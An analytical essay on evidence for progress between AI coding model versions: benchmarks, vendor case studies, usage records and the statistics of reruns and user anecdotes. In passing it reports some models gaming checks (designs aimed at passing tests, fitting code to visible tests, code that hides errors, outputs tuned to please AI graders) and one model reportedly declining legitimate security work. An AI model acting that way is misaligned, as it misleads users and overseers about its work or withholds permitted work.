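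The newest model METR tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, so the apparently flat stretch covers about seven months. The claim of no progress for over a year depends on models from the following months, which METR didn't test. A postscript says newer models might be better, but fairly adds that people had also claimed large gains throughout 2025. Later evidence makes a long standstill unlikely. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored more than twice as high as Opus 4.8 on the 50 hardest FrontierCode tasks, where maintainers set the criteria, though it is also more expensive.

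### Quality on tasks that both versions solved

When a new version solves more tasks, its average code quality may change only because the tasks are different. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, Linköping University, July 2026) avoids this problem by comparing patches only for tasks that both an older and a newer model had solved. The study used automated tools instead of human reviewers, which is cheaper and more consistent but measures less of what a maintainer cares about.

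Sun and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and two DeepSeek models in the same harness on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 Python tasks. Opus 4.6 solved 133 tasks and Sonnet 4 solved 108, with 71 in common. DeepSeek V3.2 solved 133 and the older DeepSeek R1 solved 79, with 56 in common. For each task that both Claude models or both DeepSeek models solved, they compared the two patches. They used CodeQL to find security, reliability and maintainability problems and CodeScene to rate how easy the code is to maintain, and they measured the processor time and memory that the program used during the tests.

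The newer models' patches were not consistently better on any of these. On 66 of the 71 tasks shared by the two Claude models, their patches had the same effect on the number of problems CodeQL reported. Opus 4.6's patches used slightly more processor time and about 2% more memory than Sonnet 4's, differences too small to matter to most users. Opus 4.6 wrote shorter patches, with a median of three changed lines compared with six for Sonnet 4, but the newer DeepSeek model wrote longer ones than its predecessor.

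This is limited evidence against progress. Only five of the Claude pairs differed on CodeQL, and even if all five had favoured Opus 4.6, the result would not have been statistically significant. Sun and colleagues point this out and say that small differences may still exist. Most bug fixes in the benchmark change only a few lines, which leaves little room for one patch to be much better than another.

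CodeQL's results on human code are a stronger reason for caution. By its measure, 50.5% of the original human patches made the code worse, compared with 5% to 15% of the models' patches. The projects' maintainers had nevertheless chosen to merge those human patches. CodeQL's results on these tasks are therefore not close to a maintainer's judgement, and two patches with the same result might receive very different reviews.

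The comparison of patch quality also leaves out the 62 tasks that Opus 4.6 solved and Sonnet 4 didn't, which matter most for whether the newer model can do something new. Sonnet 4 solved 37 tasks that Opus 4.6 didn't. That is a lot for a newer and more expensive model to miss, but each attempt had a spending limit of $0.50, which may have stopped Opus 4.6 before it finished. The two models are also from different product lines, so the study can't show that age alone explains their differences.

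## Customer case studies and company usage records

The Linköping researchers gave each pair of models the same tasks and counted the failures. Customers quoted at a model's launch rarely do either. But they work on large private projects unlike anything in a benchmark, and some have already tried the same job with an older version of the model.

### Launch testimonials

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July 2026, includes 24 statements from customers with early access. About half praise the model's accuracy, care or judgement. Roughly nine concern harder, longer or larger tasks, eight mention cost, tokens or speed, and two praise clearer answers or explanations. Some statements make several of these claims. Only one describes a particular job that earlier models failed, an automated routine for keeping customers who might leave. "Previous models didn't pass; Opus 5 hit 100%,"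 the customer says, without naming the models or giving the number of attempts.

Twelve of the 24 customers name an earlier Opus model, eight give a figure, and none gives a number of tasks. Six of the figures compare Opus 5 with a named earlier Opus model. Two of those six cover only tokens or delay, and three concern document analysis, financial modelling and legal editing. The sixth comes from the app-building company Lovable, which reports a 22% gain over Opus 4.7 on its hardest coding tasks. But Opus 5 replaced Opus 4.8, and "22%" could mean a rise from 50% to 61% or from 50% to 72%. So none of the 24 customers gives a figure for how much better Opus 5 is at programming than Opus 4.8.

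Anthropic's own text on the page has a more useful example. At a trading firm, Opus 5 took one session to write the software that takes in a new exchange's market data. Earlier models had failed at the job even when the firm's engineer gave them detailed plans. This is a claim that Opus 5 can do real software work that earlier models couldn't, and it would be stronger if Anthropic had reported how many times those models tried.

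The evidence from OpenAI's customers and partners is no more consistent. On OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation reports that Astra beat the foundation's human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like puzzles. The figure is precise and comes from the organisation that makes the test, but it concerns puzzles and is given without an older model's score for comparison. OpenAI also describes how its own engineers used Astra to find a memory bottleneck that slowed Codex in a test environment. The fix cut delays by a factor of 25 and raised peak memory use by about 30%. These numbers measure the value of the fix but don't show whether an older model would also have found it.

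In November 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model offered to approved organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the first testimonials describe Mythos 5.2 solving problems and finding issues that other models don't. He believes that AI wrote the statements, though he finds them more substantial than earlier testimonials. If he is right, how well they are written doesn't show how impressed the customers were.

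GitHub (2026), which sells access to Fable 5.2 through its Copilot product, reports three separate improvements from its early testing. The model solved more tasks than Fable 5.1, took fewer steps, and completed hard tasks that earlier models had missed. GitHub gives no figures for any of these in its summary. In June, its product chief had praised Fable 5's "autonomy and reliability" in a statement reprinted by Enterprise AI World, but did not compare it to any named model. GitHub's newer claim that Fable 5.2 improves on Fable 5.1 is plausible, since Anthropic lists Fable 5.2 at 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 and Fable 5.1 at 32.4%, both at the second-highest effort setting.

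Anthropic's launch page, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), has separate entries for performance, collaboration, cost and speed. Under performance, it reports that Sonnet 5.5 scored 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against 10.3% for Sonnet 5. Early testers' opinions appear under collaboration, next to a claim that the model writes more clearly. Under cost, it says the price per token is unchanged, but a task costs up to 30% less because the model needs fewer tokens.

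### How a quotation gets onto the page

Anthropic calls the customer comments on its Fable 5 launch page "a selection". It chooses which companies get early access and which of their comments to print. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes how a few companies got a pre-production version of Opus 4.6 days before the public release, tried their hardest problems on it, and sent feedback that shaped the final version. The companies' products depend on Anthropic's models, and the version they tested may differ from the one on sale.

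Some of the testing was careful. At bolt.new, which makes a tool for building web apps, testers didn't share early impressions, to avoid biasing one another. The previous model had failed five or more times to fix a chart bug for one developer there. Opus 4.6 diagnosed it on the first try, finding eight database queries running at once and others that bypassed the project's rate limit.

Chance can produce this kind of apparent gain in reach even when the new version is no better. If both versions solve a certain kind of bug in 30% of attempts, the old version will fail five times in a row on 17% of these bugs (0.7⁵), and the new version will solve 30% of those on its first try. Out of 100 developers with one such bug each, about five will see the old version fail five times and the new one succeed immediately. They will report it sincerely, and a vendor needs only one such report for a case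 study. The developer could have guarded against this by giving the old version a few more attempts on the same day.

Customers may also change the reasoning effort when they change models. Alexandre Pesant of Lovable tried Opus 4.6 on a side project involving subway routes, where earlier models had stalled. It "went further than others", but he had set it to maximum effort, and an older model might also have gone further with more effort.

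Longer interviews have the same selection problem. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a series of customer profiles, Silas Alberti of Cognition calls Fable 5 one of the step changes that come about once a year. His view fits Fable 5's large lead over Opus 4.8 on FrontierCode, but Cognition built that benchmark, so the two are not independent evidence. In another profile, Anthropic calls Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, an unusually neutral judge because it supports every major model. That is a fair point about Cursor's incentives, but Anthropic still chose to publish the interview.

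### Migrations and old bugs

The most striking customer stories compare a model with people. Early in Fable 5's testing, the payments company Stripe reported that the model had finished a migration across 50 million lines of Ruby code in a day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a tester who migrated 680,000 lines in less than a day instead of weeks. Both savings are large if the estimates are right, but a buyer can't tell from them how the previous version would have done. A migration often consists of thousands of similar small edits, so an older model might have managed it in three days, or at twice the cost.

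A model's success on a problem that people had failed to solve is also hard to interpret. TechSpot relays a claim by the investment firm Millennium that Fable 5.1 found the cause of a rare crash, unexplained for four to five years, in another company's library. The bug may have been very hard, or nobody may have had much reason to pursue it. The app-building company Base44 had reserved changes to the core of its platform for its most senior engineers, and Anthropic reports that Base44 now trusts Fable 5 with its most challenging engineering. Older models may have been unable to do that work, or Base44 may never have let them try.

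The best example in Anthropic's Opus 5.5 announcement is one of the company's own tests. Anthropic asked the model to cut loading times across every page of a web app, and it succeeded 39 times out of 40. Opus 5 achieved smaller improvements and changed how the app behaved. Both models had the same task, Opus 5 is the right model to compare against, and 39 successes are too many to be luck. But Anthropic gives no success count for Opus 5, so readers can't tell whether it failed every time or only most of the time.

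### Firefox's 423 security fixes

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in its Firefox browser in a typical month of 2025. Thurrott's *Mozilla Patched 423 Security Vulnerabilities in Firefox in April* reports 61 fixes in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* credits Mythos Preview with finding 271 of the bugs fixed in April, all of them repaired in Firefox 150. Outsiders reported another 41. The remaining 111 were split roughly equally among other bugs found by Mythos Preview, bugs found by other models, and bugs found by other techniques such as fuzzing, which feeds a program malformed input. In total, Mythos Preview found about 308 of the bugs and other models found about 37.

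Mozilla's engineers confirmed that these bugs were real and fixed them. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, but it bases that rating on how the program crashes and does not usually build a working attack. Most high-severity bugs could not compromise the browser on their own. People also did much of the work. More than 100 contributed code, and others sorted the reports, tested fixes and managed releases. Mozilla does not say how much it cost to run the models.

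In February, Mozilla scanned nearly 6,000 files with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and found 22 confirmed security bugs, according to Digital Citizen's *Claude Mythos Found 271 Vulnerabilities in Firefox*. The count rose about twelvefold from 22 to 271, but Mozilla had also built its own harness in between. In this harness, the model writes and runs a test case for each suspected bug and discards any that it can't reproduce. Mozilla names more capable models and better harnesses as the two main causes of the change. It also ran Opus 4.6 in the new harness and found "an impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities, but it doesn't give the exact number, which would help to separate the two causes.

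Mozilla found that swapping a better model into the finished system improved every stage, from finding a possible bug to proving and explaining it. Mozilla had also already found some of the easier bugs with Opus 4.6, which made the later search harder. But it may have searched far more intensively in April, which would turn up more bugs with any model.

Some of the bugs were 15 or 20 years old, and fuzzers had missed one for years, so they were hard to find with earlier methods. But Opus 4.6 had been available for only about two months, so the bugs' age doesn't show that it couldn't find them.

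### A C compiler written by 16 agents

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described a project in which 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents wrote a C compiler, which translates programs written in C into processor instructions. His account, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, reports that the project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The agents produced about 100,000 lines of Rust. Their compiler could build Linux for three types of processor and passed 99% of a demanding set of compiler tests.

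Carlini worked mainly on the tests and the harness. When the agents began to compile Linux, they all hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. He then used GCC, an established compiler, for most of the Linux files and the new compiler for the rest. This let each agent work on a different bug, and the same model might have failed without it.

Carlini had also given earlier Claude models the same project. Opus 4.5 was the first to write a compiler that passed large test suites, but that compiler could not compile any large real program, while the one Opus 4.6 wrote could. This is better evidence than the Firefox case that the newer model can solve harder problems, because both models had the same job and the older one failed at a definite point. The main weakness is that he reports no budget or number of attempts for Opus 4.5, so some of the difference could come from improvements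 in his methods.

The compiler was far from a replacement for GCC. It relied on GCC for a small part of the Linux start-up code, and its programs ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all optimisation turned off. Soon after Anthropic published the code, a user complained that it could not compile even a "hello world" program, because it did not find the standard header files on that machine. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used LLVM compiler system, compared it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team and thought that parts of the design were aimed at passing the tests. C compilers are also a standard subject with many public examples. The result was still progress over Opus 4.5, which had faced the same familiar subject.

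### Cursor's browser

Cursor described an even larger project in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026). Hundreds of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 worked for close to a week on a web browser and wrote more than a million lines of code. Cursor said it used trillions of tokens across its long-running projects but did not publish the cost of the browser. Its staff designed the system that coordinated the agents, after an earlier design that gave all agents equal status worked badly.

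A developer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to build the published code but got errors. The project's automated builds were failing too. Cursor's agents or staff later repaired the code, and others could then run the browser and open web pages, which were recognisable but had visible faults. Critics also pointed out that the "from scratch" browser used existing components to read HTML and CSS, the languages that define a page's content and appearance.

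Cursor found GPT-5.2 better at long autonomous work than the alternatives and better at planning than GPT-5.1-Codex, but it did not publish a browser built by the older model for comparison. The browser's million lines of code are a measure of volume, on which an agent that writes too much code will score well. Whether the browser starts and how many standard web tests it passes would be much better measures, and the same tests could be run on a browser built by an older model.

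### OpenAI's record of its own research

A case study describes a job that someone chose to write about, whereas a usage record can cover every job in a period, including the failures. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI published a record of its researchers' AI use in September 2026. Willison (2026) thought that a chart of the median researcher's daily use best illustrated how rapidly the use of coding agents had grown at the company. But heavier use can result from lower prices, better tools or changed habits as well as from a better model.

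OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 23% without help in March and 46% in October. This figure is more informative because the total includes tasks that the agents failed, so the rate can't rise merely because people use agents more.

The overall success rate of agents can rise because people change which tasks they give them. OpenAI reports 79% success for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models to users. If a company gave agents only these two kinds of work and neither success rate changed, increasing monitoring from 10% of the tasks to 40% would raise the overall rate from 30% to 47%. Researchers may well learn to hand over the kinds of task that agents do well. They may also give better agents harder work, which would hide part of a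 real improvement.

OpenAI also updated the Codex harness in September, and researchers had seven months to learn how to write better instructions. OpenAI released several models in that time, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so the 23-point rise can't be attributed to any one of them. Task lengths are also uncertain, because nobody times a person doing the same work. If OpenAI changed how it estimates them, easier tasks could move into the two-to-four-hour group and raise the completion rate.

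The doubling probably reflects real progress in what researchers can delegate. To find out how much of it comes from solving harder problems, OpenAI could run its October agents on the tasks that agents failed in March, and rerun the March model on those tasks in the October harness.

### Epoch AI's estimates for Codex

Epoch AI studied the public code of Codex itself, where OpenAI's engineers record each accepted change. From 7,524 changes merged between April 2025 and June 2026, it selected the work of 41 core contributors. Three AI models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) estimated how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each change, and Epoch AI took the middle estimate. It then added up the hours for each contributor on each working day:

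| Quarter | Contributor-days | Days with at least 12 hours of estimated work | Days with at least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, second (part) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| 2025, third | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| 2025, fourth | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| 2026, first | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| 2026, second (part) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

No one can do more than 24 hours of work in a day, so the last column suggests that AI did some of the work. The 2.0% in the first row comes from only two days out of 101, so the second half of 2025 is a more reliable baseline. The share grew about tenfold from there.

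Unlike OpenAI's record, this one leaves out failures because it includes only merged changes. It also doesn't show that individual tasks became harder. An engineer can reach a daily total of 24 hours by running several agents at once on eight routine three-hour changes. The largest single change each contributor merged would better indicate how difficult a task the model can handle.

The estimating models are another source of error. On a typical change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, enough to move many days across the 24-hour line. This affects the trend less than the level, because the same three models made the estimates every quarter. The trend could still be biased if newer coding agents write longer code for the same feature and the models estimate more hours for it as a result, although Epoch AI instructed the models not to rely on the number of lines.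 Epoch AI treats its results as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

### What a case study would need

To show that a new version of a model can solve problems the old one couldn't, a company has to give both versions the same job, with the same starting code, harness, effort setting and budget. It should choose the job before it knows how either version does on it. Each version needs several attempts, and the company has to report all of them, along with any human help. The new version should succeed at least twice. The old one should fail often enough to rule out bad luck, which takes more attempts than most customers make. A model that succeeds 26% of the time still has about a 1 in 20 chance of failing ten times in a row. Someone other than the vendor should check the results against a standard set in advance.

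Mozilla could run such a test on bugs it has already fixed by restoring the old code and having Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview each search the relevant files ten times in the finished harness. The 271 bugs from the announcement would be a poor choice because Mythos Preview is already known to be able to find them. The 41 that outsiders reported in April would be much fairer, since neither model was used to select them.

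## Practitioners who test new versions on their own work

Some companies keep a fixed set of problems from their own work and run each new model on it. Model developers can't train on tasks they have never seen, and the tasks resemble the work the company would pay for. But outsiders usually get only a sentence or two about the result.

### A start-up that saw little progress in 2025

*Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit* (2025), a much-discussed essay on the forum LessWrong, describes such testing at ZeroPath. Its author, who writes as lc, started the company with three friends in 2024 to find security flaws in customers' code with AI. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out, they replaced GPT-4o with it, and their young internal benchmark immediately began to saturate. The new model was also better at describing flaws and judging their severity.

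lc then tried nearly every major release. Claude 3.6 (users' name for the October 2024 update of 3.5 Sonnet) brought a small gain and Claude 3.7 a smaller one. OpenAI's new reasoning models, which think at length before they answer, made no significant difference. ZeroPath's scanner had improved a lot since August 2024, but lc credited ordinary engineering. Founders of other AI start-ups, in different industries, mostly told lc the same story: a launch with good benchmark scores, then mediocre results on their own evaluations.

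lc published no scores and no number of tasks. ZeroPath also had something to gain from the conclusion, since a company that sells software built around a model is worth more if the model alone isn't enough. But lc did correct the essay. In replies collected under *All of lc's Comments + Replies*, lc conceded that the first wording had exaggerated the problem and that 3.7 was better, "just underwhelming". By then 3.7 was doing most of ZeroPath's work.

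### Three explanations and the replies

lc first suspected cheating. AI companies have strong reasons to exaggerate, no court has punished one for training on test questions, and almost every benchmark in OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements had a public test set. lc guessed that this was part of the answer.

In the comments, one reader pointed to Kagi, a search company that tests models on mostly unpublished questions and got a ranking much like the public ones. Kagi's percentages are consistent with a test of 62 questions, of which GPT-4.5 answered 43 correctly and GPT-4o 30. Leaked answers can't easily explain that gain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 33 and Claude 3.6 answered 27, which is weak evidence of a difference. A Google DeepMind employee wrote that the company works hard to keep test data out of training, but also tunes its models towards well-known benchmarks and probably overfits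 to some of them. Such tuning can make scores rise faster than usefulness without any fraud.

lc also thought that benchmarks might measure the wrong thing. Most resembled exams, with self-contained questions that a model could answer in a few hundred tokens. To find a flaw in a customer's product, a model has to navigate more code than fits in its context window, work out whom the program is supposed to trust, and spot where the code breaks that rule. An OpenAI employee who runs evaluations replied that lc should have said "narrow" instead of "bullshit". Gains in mathematics and tightly defined coding were large, and nobody yet knew how far they carried over to other work.

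The maker of a coding agent, commenting on SWE-bench, thought newer models had mainly become better at fetching the code they needed and were only somewhat smarter when given the same code. If so, a company whose harness already chose the code for the model would have missed most of the improvement.

The third explanation was that developers train models to sound smart. ZeroPath's customers wanted to hear only about flaws that an attacker could exploit in a live product. Even when fully instructed to report only those, models kept flagging harmless code as a "potential" problem. lc blamed training for live conversation, where raising a possible problem seems smarter than confirming that the code is fine. A more fluent model could make this worse, because its false alarms would be harder to dismiss. A commenter who worked on a similar product had a good remedy. The model must supply an input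 that triggers the flaw, and a program checks that the input at least reaches the suspect line.

The same commenter had also seen no benefit from OpenAI's reasoning models, but wasn't sure the models were the problem, because they clearly needed different prompts and the commenter's team had not yet put serious work into writing them. Another reader asked whether ZeroPath had simply put each new model into a harness tuned for an old one, which would make the old model's baseline unfairly high.

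That reader also wondered whether scores on ZeroPath's benchmark could still rise much. This is the most damaging question, because a test that began to saturate with 3.5 Sonnet could not have shown much further progress. Saturation doesn't explain everything, though, because lc's developers also found few additional bugs in real code with the later models.

### What practitioners have reported since

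With the next generation of models, lc seems to have abandoned the essay's verdict. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a reader asked whether lc's experience had changed. lc apparently replied, "Completely different," and called the flaws that ZeroPath was finding with the latest Codex models "crazy".

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, noticed a similar change. According to *AI and software security* (2026), he closed curl's bug bounty in January 2026 to stem a flood of poor AI-written reports, and the reports improved as more people used Opus 4.5 and its rivals. By April, he was spending hours a day on security reports, "many of them really good", according to a note of his that Willison (2026) quotes. His account is persuasive because he had criticized such reports and has to check whether each bug is real.

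Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* found that the number of serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. Those counts also rise when more people look for vulnerabilities.

Counts of new bugs are also a poor way to compare versions because they depend on how many bugs are left to find. Claude Mythos Preview found hundreds of security bugs in Firefox, but Stenberg reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that it found just one in curl. A penetration tester's review of the sceptics' case, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* (2026), calls the curl result real but not decisive. People had been sending Stenberg good AI-assisted reports for months, so Mythos may have had fewer bugs left to find. Testing each version on the same set of old, known flaws avoids this problem.

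AI bug-finding still had clear limits in July 2026. ZeroPath's *Introducing CatastropheBench* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 could take control of important programs such as nginx and PostgreSQL, including releases from 2010 and 2015, through flaws they hadn't been told about. Neither model succeeded in 19 runs, although Opus 5 refused to take part in ten of its runs. Because both models scored zero, the test can't show which is better, but it could detect improvement in later models.

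### A secret test of finding flaws

*DeepsecBench* (Ubl and Dodds, 2026) compared models on 50 files from an open-source project, as the code stood just before its maintainers fixed many vulnerabilities. People had confirmed 231 flaws. Each model searched the code three times, and the published figures are medians. Precision is the share of a model's reported flaws that were real. A judge model decided whether reported flaws outside the list of 231 were real.

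| Model and effort | Known flaws found | Precision | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, medium | 24 | 92.3% | $14.94 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 41 | 95.5% | $43.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium | 49 | 94.3% | $17.95 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 71 | 96.3% | $55.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, medium | 13 | 61.9% | $10.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, max | 13 | 81.3% | $7.56 |
| Claude Opus 5, medium | 57 | 70.5% | $31.96 |
| Claude Opus 5, max | 65 | 88.0% | $127.93 |

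GPT-5.6 Sol at medium effort found more flaws than GPT-5.5 at xhigh, at less than half the cost, so a user could not have matched the newer model by raising the older one's effort. The high precision suggests that false alarms, which lc had complained about, had become a much less serious problem, at least for OpenAI's models in this harness.

The jump from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is larger still. If Opus 4.8's three runs each found 13 flaws with no overlap, the total of 39 would still be fewer than Opus 5 found in a typical run at medium effort. But Opus 4.8 oddly cost less at max effort than at medium, so it may have stopped early or declined some of the work. Ubl and Dodds left out Claude Fable 5 because it declines security tasks, and a new version that is merely more willing to do them would also find more flaws.

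They keep the project's name secret, and argue that a model which had memorised the fixes would have found nearly all the flaws. That rules out wholesale memorisation, but the fixes are public, so a newer model might still have memorised some of them. Their employer, Vercel, promotes the scanner used in the test and sells the service through which they ran the models.

### How a changed prompt reordered the models

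Zencoder (2026), which sells software for coordinating several AI models, ran 15 models on SWE-bench Pro in early 2026. In the first set-up, the models got the benchmark's usual detailed instructions. A bug in the testing software then created a second, in which they got only a short description of each problem but could see the failing tests their code had to pass.

With detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 came first and GPT-5.4 third. With the short descriptions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first and GPT-5.4 fell to fifth, while Gemini 3 Pro fell from seventh to thirteenth. The gains between older and newer models changed too:

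| Older and newer model | Gain with detailed instructions | Gain with short description and visible tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | 5.2 points | 27.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | 1.2 points | 9.6 points |
| GPT-5.2 Codex → GPT-5.3 Codex | 2.7 points | 14.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro → 3.1 Pro | 0.3 points | 6.4 points |
| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | 4.1 points | 2.6 points |

Zencoder concludes that differences between models are easier to see on vague tasks than on tasks with precise instructions. That is plausible, but the second set-up also rewarded models for fitting their code to tests they could see, so Sonnet 4.6 may have been better at diagnosing problems, at passing visible tests, or at both.

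Some of the differences had little to do with programming. GPT-5.2 Codex gave up on many tasks when it ran into a problem, such as a code checker that wouldn't run. GPT-5.3 Codex at first returned nothing for about a fifth of the tasks, until Zencoder instructed it to finish the job regardless. Google's command-line tool crashed without warning on some projects, which initially lowered Gemini's scores by about 15%. A team that looked only at pass rates would have attributed all of these failures to the model.

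A better prompt can also make a new model look like a bigger advance than it is. In *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection*, Walker (2026) tested Opus 4.6 for ZeroPath on 435 functions with known flaws. In the strictest comparison with earlier work, the model succeeded only if it reported a flaw in the original function and none in the repaired one. Opus 4.6 scored 23.2% when it had to justify each finding and consult a second agent, but only 13.6% when it was simply asked for a list of flaws. GPT-4 had scored 12.9% in a 2024 study, so much of the apparent progress came from the prompt, although the scores aren't strictly comparable because the 2024 study asked a simpler yes-or-no question.

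### The rerun trap

Teams often build a private test by saving tasks that the current model fails and trying them on the next version. Suppose a team has saved 20 such tasks. The old version tried each one once and failed, but it has a 30% chance of solving each of them on any attempt. The new version tries all 20 and solves nine.

The new version solved nine tasks, but the real gain is about three. The old version's score on this list is zero only because the team chose tasks it had just failed. If it tried them again, it would solve about six (20 × 0.3). Even the gain of three could be luck, since the old version would solve nine or more on a rerun about 11% of the time.

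Walker's data show the same effect. With the best-scoring prompt, Opus 4.6 found 83 of the 435 flaws in all three runs and another 77 in only one or two. The total hardly changed from run to run, but on average any one run found about 26 flaws that another had missed (77/3). A team that saved the first run's misses and gave them to a "new version" that was actually the same model would have reported about 26 new discoveries.

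A list of failures also can't reveal what a new version has lost, because it contains nothing that the old version solved.

Trying each task several times makes it easier to tell a real difference from chance. In the example, the old version succeeded six times in 20 and the new one nine, and two equally good versions would differ by that much about a third of the time. If both versions tried each task five times and kept the same success rates, the old one would succeed about 30 times in 100 and the new one about 45. Two equally good versions would differ by that much only about 3% of the time.

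### A procedure for a small team

1. **Fix the tasks before the new version comes out.** Twenty recent jobs are enough to start with. They should include routine work and jobs the old version solved, as well as its failures. The team restores the code to its state before each job, removes the later history so that an agent can't copy the answer, and writes down what counts as success.

2. **Run both versions again, at least five times per task.** Old results won't do, because the harness may have changed. SemiAnalysis describes three bugs in Claude Code that affected users during March and April 2026. A team that tested Opus 4.6 in March and its successor in late April might have credited the new model with Anthropic's repairs to the harness.

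3. **Keep the harness and budget the same.** Both versions get the same tools, time limit and spending limit. The first comparison should use the team's existing prompt, which shows what happens if it simply switches models. If the new version disappoints, the team can spend equal time adapting the prompt to each version on separate practice tasks, then run the comparison again.

4. **Hide which version wrote the code.** Someone who won't be reviewing removes the models' names and reports, then shuffles the patches. To save time, reviewers can read one randomly chosen passing patch per task from each version, or at most 40 patches. They should look for code that conceals errors. In *Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing*, lc gives the example of a function that returns zero when a database query fails, which can pass a test while giving the user a wrong number.

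5. **Log the cost and the reason for every failure.** The log should include time, tokens and spending on failed attempts, and should list crashes and refusals separately from wrong answers. Twenty tasks, two versions and five attempts make 200 runs. At the $1.35 per task that Zencoder recorded for Opus 4.6, they would cost $270.

6. **Compare results task by task, and recheck apparent breakthroughs.** Pairing the results makes small gains easier to detect. If only the new version solved a task, the old one should get ten more attempts. A model with a 30% chance of success fails 15 times in a row only about 0.5% of the time.

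## Why user anecdotes are weak evidence

In April 2026 Anthropic had two versions of Claude Opus review the code changes that had introduced a bug into Claude Code, its coding agent. Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 didn't, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. After a release, users post similar stories about the new version doing a job that the old one failed at. Anthropic doesn't say how many times each version tried, and a user may well have tried each only once.

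### What chance produces on its own

If two equally good versions of a model each solve a task half the time, a user who tries both once has a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5) of seeing the new one succeed and the old one fail, and the same chance of seeing the reverse. Out of 10,000 such users, about 2,500 will see an apparent breakthrough and 2,500 an apparent decline, and all 5,000 can describe what happened accurately.

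If two versions have the same success rate *p* on a task and a user tries each once, the chance that the old one fails and the new one succeeds is *p*(1 − *p*). This chance is highest, at 25%, when *p* is 50%, and falls to 16% when *p* is 80% and about 5% when *p* is 95%. False breakthroughs are therefore most common on tasks that a model completes about half the time, which are a natural choice for trying out a new version.

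Users may report that an old model failed a task and the new version solved it, but a real improvement makes this outcome only slightly more common. If both versions solve the task 50% of the time and their attempts are independent, the old one fails and the new one succeeds in 25% of comparisons. If the new version solves it 60% of the time, that happens in 30% of comparisons. A reader can hardly tell a ten-point improvement from none based on one such report.

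Repeated attempts make an anecdote much stronger evidence. If both versions succeed half the time, five failures by the old one followed by five successes by the new one would happen about once in a thousand (0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024). Someone who sees this on their own task has good reason to think something changed. A reader who finds the story on a busy forum has reason to be a little more careful, because if 10,000 people ran the same ten attempts, about ten would get that result by luck.

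### How far one report should move a belief

Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that a new version is better reads one favourable post. Assume that users praise a release 90% of the time when it is better and 70% of the time when it is not. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is better becomes:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45/0.80 ≈ 56%

The belief rises by only six points because users would probably have praised the release even if it were no better. Under the same assumptions, one complaint changes the belief more, lowering it from 50% to 25%, because users complain 10% of the time when the release is better and 30% of the time when it is not.

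Ten independent reports, all favourable, would raise it to about 93%. Nine favourable reports and one complaint would raise it to only 76%, but a reader who never sees the complaint would put it at 91%.

Users may also praise a model for its fluency rather than for solving harder problems, as with Arena's votes, and they can dislike a more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that most feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative, although he thinks it can solve extremely hard problems. He attributes the negative feedback to the model often misjudging what the user wants. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with". We can't tell from the complaints or Altman's concession which programming tasks the model can solve. But the users may have noticed something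 that benchmarks miss, since Mowshowitz also finds Astra very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly.

### Why a hundred posts are not a hundred observations

People in one online discussion may have read the same announcement, copied the same demonstration prompt and used the same harness on the same day. Many also read other comments before writing their own. If someone calls a model lazy in a popular early post, later users may describe an ordinary failure as laziness.

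Statisticians have a formula for how much such overlap costs. If every pair of reports has the same correlation ρ, then *n* reports are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If posts in the same discussion have a modest correlation of 0.1, 100 of them provide about as much information as nine independent reports, and 1,000 provide about as much as ten. Two unrelated discussions of 50 posts each provide about as much as 17. A reader therefore learns more from a second group of users than from hundreds of extra comments by the first group.

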